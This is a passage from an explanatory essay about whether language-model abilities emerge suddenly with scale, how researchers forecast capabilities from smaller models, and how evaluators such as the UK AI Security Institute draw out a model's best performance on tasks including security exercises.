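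GPT-3's three-digit addition fits this description well. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. There was no version between the last two, so the results don't show how steeply accuracy rose within that thirteenfold increase in size.

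Their programming example comes from the Google models that Austin and colleagues tested. When the number of parameters roughly doubled, from 68 billion to 138 billion, the share of generated programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13%. That share had hardly changed over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This is a weaker case, because a model whose programs work 6% of the time already has some of the ability.

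Wei and colleagues collected many more examples and found that the same ability can appear at different sizes in different model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, but LaMDA, a Google model, did so only at 68 billion. They add that better training data could lower the size needed.

A failure at one size can also be misleading. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters but not the suggested change in design, later did better than chance.

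### Three hundred tokens without a mistake

The strongest objection is that the scoring creates the jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this case in 2023. They assume that a model's accuracy on each token improves smoothly as the model grows. If an answer has *L* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then the chance that the whole answer is right is:

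accuracy = *p*^*L*

The average number of wrong tokens is *L* × (1 − *p*). For a 300-token answer, the same progress looks very different on the two measures.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 300 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.5% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

As per-token accuracy improves by less than two percentage points, the number of wrong tokens per answer falls steadily from six to almost none, but the share of perfect answers jumps from almost zero to three in four.

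The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less dramatic. Suppose that every sum has four digits and that the model gets each digit right independently. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to per-digit accuracies of 32%, 53% and 95%. Between the two largest versions, accuracy per digit less than doubles, although the score rises tenfold.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by asking models in the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers jumped when they required the exact answer, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, explains that exact matching scores an answer that is off by one digit the same as one that is off by a billion.

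Small tests can make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets one sum in 1,000 right will score zero on a test of 100 sums about nine times out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues used much larger tests and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple choice. Several of LaMDA's jumps in performance on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the scoring used the probabilities the model gave to the options instead of only its top choice.

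One of their measures could have missed some jumps, though, because it mainly picks out curves that are flat before they rise. They searched all the BIG-Bench results with an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the median step from one model size to the next. Four models that score 4%, 5%, 6% and 90% get an emergence score of 86. Four that score 4%, 8%, 20% and 90% get only about 7, even though the last step is still 70 points.

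Jumps in multiple-choice scores need a further explanation. A tiny change in probability can turn a wrong answer to a single question into the right one. But a benchmark averages thousands of questions, and if models began to answer each one correctly at a different size, the average would rise gradually. It jumps only if many answers become correct at about the same model size. This could happen if models of that size have learned something all those questions depend on, such as answering with a letter.

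### How well the calculation fits a web page

A web page can be coded correctly in many ways, unlike a sum, which has one right answer. For example, a model can write a button's colour as `blue` or `#0000ff`, and the visitor sees the same button. A token that differs from a reference program is often not a mistake, so requiring a model to match every token is much stricter than requiring it to produce a good page.

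Many real mistakes also do little harm. Suppose that only 20 of a page's 300 tokens, such as its brackets, can ruin it. The page then works 82% of the time with 99% accuracy per token, and 98% of the time with 99.9% accuracy. The same improvement in accuracy raised the success rate from 5% to 74% in the table, but here it would be hard to notice.

Errors in code are also not independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their assumption of independence is untrue. A model that gets a component's name wrong will probably repeat the error each time it uses that component. When errors cluster like this, more pages have no errors, so the success rate is higher than the formula predicts for the same average accuracy.

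Simple layouts should therefore improve gradually with model size, especially if people judge them by how many elements look right. Shameem's React balance is closer to the sum, because one failed step makes it useless. A chart of how often such a balance works could rise steeply even if the underlying code improved smoothly. These predictions come from the arithmetic, and GPT-3's results on Python functions cannot confirm them for web pages.

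### Jumps that survive gradual scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring problem. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' error in predicting the right answer fell even at sizes where the usual scores stayed near chance. They agreed that exact matching can hide gradual progress, but did not think it fully explained the sudden improvements, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long, perfect answer.

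In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used a continuous measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answer, and still saw emergence on two benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They also point out that the outcome people care about is often all-or-nothing. If a missing bracket stops a page from loading, the user gains nothing from the other 299 tokens. For that user, a rise from 5% to 74% working pages is a real change, even if the underlying improvement was smooth.

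Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, rather than by size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 test sets, whatever their size.

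On eight of the test sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold was the same even though the four sets differed in language and type of answer.

Du and colleagues also explain how a gradual score can mislead. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used for LaMDA, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always gives A 100% and is right a quarter of the time averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The second model is no better at answering the questions, but its score is half as high. In the experiments, the Brier score improved before the loss reached the threshold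 but was still no better than guessing. Some of the smooth progress in other studies could therefore come from models that became less confident in their wrong answers.

Du and colleagues write, however, that performance "gradually climbs" past the threshold, so the curve bends there rather than jumping. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to their data and their way of dividing text into tokens. A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text, so the result weakens the idea that an ability appears only in models above a certain size. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA 13B did better on MMLU than GPT-3, which has 13 times as many parameters.

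Some artificial tasks do require a minimum network size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a network cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, and presents this as a counterexample to the claim that emergence is a mirage. Nobody has shown that addition or writing web pages has such a minimum at the sizes where scores jumped, so GPT-3's ability at both could still have improved smoothly with size.

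### Training the same model twice

Most charts of emergence show one model at each size, because large models are expensive to train. But two models of the same size can turn out differently if they are trained from different seeds. The seed is a number that determines the model's random starting weights and, usually, the order of its training data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained from different seeds, even when the data was in the same order.

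Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this variation can produce jumps. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks succeeding and others failing badly. The share that succeeded rose with network size.

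Suppose the chance that a training run produces a model with a certain ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size may well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. With different random seeds, it might seem to appear at the second or the fourth. The jump in ability between the two models is real, but where it falls depends partly on the seeds, and the chance of success rises gradually with size.

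The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a gradual measure, the error on the worst token in each answer, so scoring alone cannot explain them. But the researchers also found a minimum size below which no network succeeded. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

A test closer to ordinary language models used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, with part of its final layers replaced by random weights. For each of several mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions, 80 copies of this model were trained further. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero while others reached 25% (chance) or more, and at higher proportions all the copies scored around chance or better. A model three times as large consistently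 scored around chance or better at 10%.

Guessing on a four-option test gives a score of 25%, so a score near zero means the model did not produce a valid choice. Much of the difference between the groups therefore came from handling the answer format rather than from knowledge of law or history. An evaluator could easily mistake this kind of jump for a gain in knowledge. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes emergence begin in weaker models, which fits the same explanation, although fine-tuning can also teach a model something new.

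These experiments used small networks or retrained copies of a single pretrained model, so they don't show how much a second GPT-3 would have differed from the first. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) gives some reason to expect smaller differences between training runs of large models. In that study, only the larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds late in training. But models whose predictions are similar on average can still get different results on some tasks.

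### Sudden changes during training

A capability can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined saved copies of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, from ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The probability of the right digit stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

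The point in training at which models succeeded varied from run to run, and some of the smallest models never succeeded. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. A chart comparing only the finished models could therefore show a jump with size just because the smaller ones had not succeeded before training ended.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. They inserted the attention patterns of 16 components from just after the jump into the copy saved just before it. This recovered most of the later performance. The earlier copy must already have contained much of what the task required, but it did not attend to the right tokens. No ordinary prompt could have supplied those patterns, so under the definition by Greenblatt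 and colleagues the earlier copy did not yet have the ability.

Components called induction heads help with this kind of repetition by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula for the number of training steps before they appear:

steps = *e*^α × *B*^β × *C*^γ

*B* is the number of text passages in each training step, *C* is their length, and the other letters are constants fitted to earlier runs. The timing of an abrupt change can therefore be roughly predictable, although this formula covers one well-studied mechanism and not a skill as broad as writing web pages.

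Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that an even smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, shifted suddenly from producing fragments to coherent words as it learned to imitate Shakespeare one letter at a time. Its average error showed no matching break. This is weak evidence for a general rule, partly because it comes from a single tiny model. One of the measures also counts correct words, which require every letter to be right, so the objection about exact matching may apply here too.

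*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, points out that a model's internals and its behaviour need not change at the same time. A model might develop the parts needed for a capability long before they affect its answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends that before claiming emergence, researchers use a gradual score where they can, separate easy tasks from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for internal progress that comes before the visible jump.

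### A sudden discovery in an existing model

Shameem's demonstrations all came from one existing model, so they cannot show that capabilities jump as models get larger. Public knowledge of what that model could do rose sharply in July 2020.

The ability to write web page code could still have appeared abruptly at some model size, long before anyone tested for it. But programming does not seem to require a model as large as GPT-3, since much smaller versions of Codex could do some of it after extensive training on Python.

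To settle the question for GPT-3, researchers would have had to give Shameem's prompt and a fixed list of requests to every version of the model. In March 2023, OpenAI's API still offered four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. If a middle-sized version had drawn most of the buttons but misplaced some, that would have suggested gradual improvement. If it had answered every description with another description, researchers would have needed to try more examples in the prompt, or brief fine-tuning on a few pairs, before concluding that it lacked the skill.

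## Forecasting studies: predicting a capability before it appears

Testing every version of GPT-3 on Shameem's requests would have shown how the skill grew with size, but only after the largest version already had it. A forecaster has to work from the weaker models alone, which is easier once their scores have started to rise. OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

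When every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. If three models all score 25% on a four-option test, scores might start to improve at the next size, at a much larger size, or never. Snell and colleagues call this problem emergence prediction, and when they published their method in 2024, they knew of no earlier one.

### Fine-tuning weak models to see ahead

Their method relies on the finding that some models too weak to beat chance on a task when only prompted could do so after fine-tuning. With more training data, even weaker models beat chance. A forecaster can therefore measure how strong a model must be to beat chance after training on thousands of examples, then on hundreds, and extrapolate to the handful of examples in a prompt.

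Snell and colleagues measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss, *L*, and describe its performance on the task with a flat line that bends upwards at one point:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*E* is the loss at which improvement begins. While *L* is above *E*, the middle term is zero and the model gets the baseline score, *B*. Once *L* falls below *E*, the score rises at a rate set by *A*. The position of the bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*, through what they call an emergence law:

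*E*(*D*) = *k* × log(*D*)^α + *C*

The constants *k*, α and *C* come from fitting the formula to the scores of many fine-tuned models. *C* is the loss at which improvement would begin with a single example, since log(1) is zero. *k* and α determine how quickly this loss changes as the data grows.

Suppose that *k* is 0.05, α is 1 and *C* is 1.8. Improvement begins at a loss of 2.23 with 5,000 examples, 2.11 with 500 and 1.88 with five. A model with a loss of 2.0 would score above chance after training on 500 examples but at chance with five examples in its prompt. The forecast is that prompting with five examples will start to work when a model's loss falls below 1.88.

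Setting *D* to the number of examples in the prompt assumes, for convenience, that a prompt acts like a very small fine-tuning run. On MMLU exam questions, giving models five examples in the prompt instead of none hardly moved the bend, but training even the smallest low-rank adapter moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Changing the weights therefore seems to matter, although Snell and colleagues did not test prompts with hundreds of examples. They also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out abilities weaker models already have or speeds up a change that happens in stronger models anyway.

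### Four forecasts that researchers could check

Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, released with copies saved at many points in training. The 3-billion-parameter copies all scored at or very near chance on four benchmarks, while the two larger models rose above chance before training ended. The researchers fitted the law only to fine-tuned versions of the small model, then checked the forecast against the larger ones.

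| Benchmark | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Error | Furthest successful forecast, in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

For the last column, the researchers removed the copies with the most training from the fit and looked for the earliest point from which a forecast still succeeded. On MMLU, they could make a good forecast from models trained with less than a quarter of the computing power used to train the first model that beat chance.

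They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the actual loss. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. This margin is fairly generous, because it equals the difference in loss between the versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 with 13 billion and 34 billion parameters. All four errors in the table are well inside it.

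However, the forecasts were less certain than they appeared. Snell and colleagues gave each one a 90% interval, but on MMLU and CoLA the actual value fell outside the interval. The results also depended on which training examples they sampled. They drew two random samples for each dataset size, and when they used only one, the error on MMLU was 0.073 or 0.244 nats, depending on the sample. The larger error is nearly as big as the difference between LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters and with 70 billion.

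### A programming forecast that nobody can check

Snell and colleagues then tried the harder APPS programming problems, which GPT-3 had failed at. LLaMA 2 did no better. With one attempt per problem, its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions solved 0.04%, and its 70-billion-parameter version solved 0.16%. These models could solve some easier problems from HumanEval and MBPP, so they had evidently learned some programming.

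Fine-tuning on APPS made improvement start at weaker models, as it had on the other tasks. The fitted law predicted that, without fine-tuning, improvement would start at a loss about 0.15 nats lower than the largest model's. To convert this loss into a model size, the researchers drew a curve through the losses of the four LLaMA 2 models and extended it. The most likely size was 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different statistical method widened the range to 225 to 830 billion.

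To check the forecast, someone would have to train a LLaMA 2 model of that size on the same data. Success on APPS by another company's model would not test the forecast, because a model pretrained on more code could gain the ability at a smaller size.

Even where the method works, it forecasts only a short way ahead. The largest version of GPT-3 was thirteen times the size of the second largest, so if both trained on the same amount of text, it needed about thirteen times the computing power, well beyond a forecast that reaches four times. The method also requires a benchmark and enough solved examples for fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning on one task may help less when a model has to combine many skills, as a software agent does.

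### Giving weak models part of the answer

A forecaster can also make the task easier until weak models start to succeed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used three ways to do this: putting the first part of a correct solution in the prompt, putting in the whole solution with some words hidden, or letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token. For a web page, the first kind of hint would be the opening lines of working code.

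A hint supplies part of the capability, so a success with one does not show that the model possesses it in the sense of Greenblatt and colleagues. Hints are useful for forecasting because a larger hint affects the score in much the same way as a larger model. van Adrichem and colleagues describe both effects with one formula:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*U* − *L*) × σ(β₁ × scale + β₂ × hint + β₃))

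Scale is the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining (or of the number of parameters), so one unit is a tenfold increase. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. *L* and *U* are the curve's lower and upper limits, *F* is the baseline performance of models without any real ability, and the β values are fitted constants.

For example, if β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 4, a hint of 0.5 adds as much as one unit of scale. A model that scores 30% with this hint would need ten times the computing power to score 30% without it. The forecaster fits the formula to small models using hints of many sizes, then sets the hint to zero and the scale to the future model's.

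The longest test used Delphi, a series of models trained with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations. On GSM8K without hints, every model below 10²² scored 2% or less. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest budget, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. They also made a forecast from only the three smallest models, each trained with at most 1/5,600 of the largest model's computing power. Across nine Delphi forecasts from different starting points, the largest error was 6.6 points.

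Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, the median forecasting error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. Ordinary extrapolation did worst on Qwen2.5, where a curve through the two smallest models implied that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly all the AIME problems. It solved 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

This forecasts much further ahead than fine-tuning did, but the Delphi result depended on several training runs per budget and on hints from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had the worked solutions in its prompt. Forecasts from each of the two simpler kinds of hint were substantially wrong beyond a tenfold extrapolation, and averaging them worked better because one was too high and the other too low. With only the original run for most budgets, the average error of the Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

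### Looking for rare successes

Repeated sampling requires only a program that checks answers, not fine-tuning data or partial solutions. With several thousand attempts, a tester can measure a success rate as low as one in 1,000 and see whether it rises from one model to the next.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a simple law to accuracy, *Q*, as a function of the computing power used in pretraining, *C*:

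−log(*Q*) = *A* / *C*^α

*A* and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is such that ten times the computing power halves the left-hand side, successive tenfold increases would take accuracy from 0.01% to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The model improves at every step, but a benchmark of a few hundred problems would show almost no improvement until the second or third increase.

On twelve benchmarks, the law predicted scores to within 2 points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power. A version that included the number of attempts predicted HumanEval pass rates to within about 3 points on average. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the first law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This means they were predicting how fast an ability would grow after it had appeared.

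Measuring rare successes directly soon becomes expensive, because at a success rate of one in a million, it takes a million attempts on average to get one success. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so a thousand attempts would cost $3 million to $5 million. In their comparison, hints gave better forecasts than repeated sampling.

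### Reading over an expert's shoulder

A model can also show partial ability in the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of a correct solution. One common mistake on HumanEval's prime number problem was to omit the check for 1, which is not prime. A model that omits this check from its own programs may still give `2` a high probability after `if n <` in a correct program written by someone else.

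In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into 80 measures, such as how often a model's most probable token matches the expert's. The most useful single measure gave extra weight to rare tokens. A combination of all 80, fitted on four reasoning benchmarks, ranked 18 models on two other benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the models' loss on ordinary web text. During training, the measures also predicted accuracy across an 18-fold increase in computing power with about half the error of existing methods.

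For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct option can serve the same purpose. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes using small models to predict a task-specific loss based on this probability, then converting that loss into accuracy. The forecasts for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were within 2 points of their actual accuracy on four tasks. Training the small models took 1% of the computing power used to train the larger ones.

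### Learning from other people's models

Few forecasters can afford to train their own series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead used about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that a few underlying abilities account for most differences in benchmark scores, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they convert computing power into those abilities. When they used these underlying abilities to forecast performance, several capabilities that others had called emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from small models. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. Snell and colleagues object that such methods assume the scores have already begun to improve.

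Public models can also be used to test whether a forecast still holds when training methods change. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining fall below. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In competition mathematics, more than the expected 2% of new models scored above it, especially in the earliest test, so computing power alone was not enough to predict what better training would achieve.

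### From base model to coding agent

Developers have a strong interest in predicting which base model will make the best coding agent after expensive post-training. An agent has to read files, edit them and run tests over many steps. Most base models can't even issue the commands correctly, so they score about zero however many attempts they make.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) start from a successful run by a leading model such as Claude Opus 5. They replay it and run the task's tests after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. They then give a base model everything that happened before this step and test it in one of three ways. They compare the resulting rankings of ten base models with the rankings of those models' post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix.

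| Test of the base model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Probability it gives to the decisive change | 0.964 |
| Choosing the decisive change over ones that failed | 0.903 |
| Writing a change that passes, in 16 attempts | 0.988 |
| RepoBench XFirst, code completion across files | 0.830 |
| HumanEval | −0.394 |

With ten models, a correlation of 0.988 means that only one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. The negative correlation for HumanEval could easily be due to chance with so few models, but it gives no reason to choose a base model by its skill at short functions.

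These results concern predicting a ranking, not when a capability will appear. The method also needs a stronger model that has already solved each task, so it cannot predict the first agent to do something that no existing agent can. It can help a company choose among its own base models or show which open models could catch up with the leaders.

### How often tasks are predictable

Most of these studies tested well-known benchmarks, and other tasks may behave less regularly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance followed a smooth, predictable relationship with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too noisily to predict, showed no trend, or jumped.

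The results could depend on small choices by the researchers. To compare models trained on different data, they have to measure loss on the same text. When this text came from the web, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to become good at answering questions about a conversation sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset, but the order reversed when the text was computer code. Performance on CommonsenseQA, one of the benchmarks that Snell and colleagues used, improved steadily in one set of experiments but not in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

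The 39% figure comes from one collection of tasks and models, so it is not a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. Krajewski and colleagues report low errors, but these are compatible with the 39% figure because they chose twelve popular benchmarks and left out the lowest scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens, instead of trying to find one formula for every task.

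Some irregularity comes from poor tuning of the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters under many different settings, such as the learning rate. When they used the best of 4 or 16 settings at each size, they could not recover a reliable scaling law for the loss. A law was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. A forecaster who tunes small models badly may wrongly conclude that nothing is predictable. Even with a well-fitted curve, small errors grow as the curve is extended.

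Nearly all these forecasts are also retrospective, which is another reason for caution. The larger models already existed, and the researchers could have revised a failed formula before publishing. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one Delphi model, is an exception because it reports a forecast registered before the largest run. The forecast used models that took 300 times less computing power and came within 0.2% of that run's final loss. This is strong evidence that pretraining loss is predictable, but a forecaster still has to predict the capability from the loss.

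### Somebody has to name the task

The methods differ in how far ahead they have worked, but mostly because they start with different amounts of information.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Longest reach in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Solved examples for training | 4.3 times the computing power |
| Direct extrapolation (Krajewski and colleagues) | Models already above chance | 6.7 times |
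| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Solutions for the model to read | 18 times |
| Partial hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions and, for the longest reach, a teacher model | 5,600 times |
| Public models (Zhang and colleagues) | Thousands of published or new scores | About three months of new models |
| Decisive step (Yu and colleagues) | Successful runs by a stronger model, with tests | From a base model to its post-trained version |

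These forecasting methods all need a task chosen in advance and a way to score it. In early 2020, OpenAI could in principle have fine-tuned the smaller versions of GPT-3 on a few hundred descriptions of page elements with their code, and estimated the scale at which two examples in a prompt would be enough. It would first have had to decide what counted as a good page, since there is no obvious chance score for a button that looks like a watermelon. The emergence law was still four years away, but fine-tuning a small model to see what it could learn was already a familiar idea.

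Forecasters lacked a reason to ask about web pages. The benchmarks APPS and HumanEval appeared in 2021, and Design2Code in 2024. The people at OpenAI who were already thinking about programming in May 2020 were collecting Python, so they would probably have made a forecast about Python functions. Even a correct forecast would not have settled whether the model could write web pages, because layouts tolerate errors that break a function. Developers can forecast the capabilities they have thought of, but to find others, they have to explore what the finished model can do.

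## Developers' and evaluators' searches for unknown capabilities

In 2020 OpenAI relied partly on the developers in its private beta to find out what GPT-3 could do. AI companies and outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research non-profit METR, now do more of this work before release. They usually start with a list of tasks, often ones that would be dangerous if malicious people used the model for them, and look for the best performance they can get from the model rather than its usual performance.

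### The steps of an elicitation effort

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can build a newsletter page with a working Subscribe button. A thorough effort would go roughly like this:

1. The team chooses a set of similar tasks, writes a test for each and records a baseline score with a plain request. It keeps some tasks back for the final measurement.
2. It reads the failures and improves the prompt, for example by telling the model to plan the page first.
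3. It adds tools, such as a browser in which the model can open its page and click the button. Researchers call the software that connects a model to its tools a scaffold.
4. It lets the model make many attempts and picks the best.
5. It fine-tunes the model on good solutions.
6. It allows a margin for whatever the first five steps missed.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers the first four steps and adds precautions. Researchers run a small pilot, check that test answers haven't leaked into the material they use to improve the model, and report failures as well as successes so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. They also look for trivial faults. When METR examined some surprisingly low scores, it found that its marking software had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks.

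### What the steps added in one evaluation

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much AISI's testers could gain without changing any weights. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual. When a model's working text grew too long, software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers to the same problem. In half the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

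| Benchmark | Usual and extended token budget | Gain from the larger budget | Success with the first answer | Success with any answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 points | 24% | 42% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 points | 58% | 64% |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 points | 55% | 65% |
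| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 points | 53% | 68% |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 points | 35% | 50% |

The last two columns are approximate because they come from the gains and ratios McFadyen and colleagues report. HealthBench gives partial marks, so "success" there means scoring above the median of 0.38.

The gains from extra tokens and extra answers overlap, since every new answer uses tokens. On HealthBench, the models made nearly all their progress within three answers, so a larger budget could add little more. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points when the model was told which ones were wrong and 9.3 when it wasn't. Some of that difference could come from ruling out wrong answers one by one, which is less impressive than knowing the right one.

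Even with these budgets, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when the tokens ran out, so the tests did not reach their limits. The FrontierMath figures are rough because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. To avoid mistaking luck for ability, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two independent runs. By that standard, newer models could do more tasks than older ones on every benchmark the researchers analysed.

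Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so tests with a small one underestimate them more. AISI found that models since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens on security tasks than standard tests allowed. According to The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the institute measured about 60% faster progress when it allowed 50 million tokens. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks.

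### Cheap improvements and wasted effort

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, included the steps that the AISI study left out. They tested an openly available programming model with 32 billion parameters on 36 exercises from a security competition for high school students. The model solved an average of 58% of them in a single attempt.

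The researchers then tried several improvements without using a stronger model or outside knowledge. They let the model make repeated attempts, take more steps in each attempt, rewrite its own instructions after reading a failed attempt, and redesign its scaffold's workflow. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 33 of its own successful runs on other exercises, which was enough to improve its test score. Training on the same runs for twice as long made its answers less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

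Rewriting the instructions worked best. With eight hours on one graphics processor, costing less than $36, it raised the score more than 40% above the baseline, to at least 81%. This comparison favors the improved score, which allows several attempts while the baseline allows one. But repeated attempts are realistic for exercises like these, because the solver can tell at once whether an answer worked and try again if it didn't.

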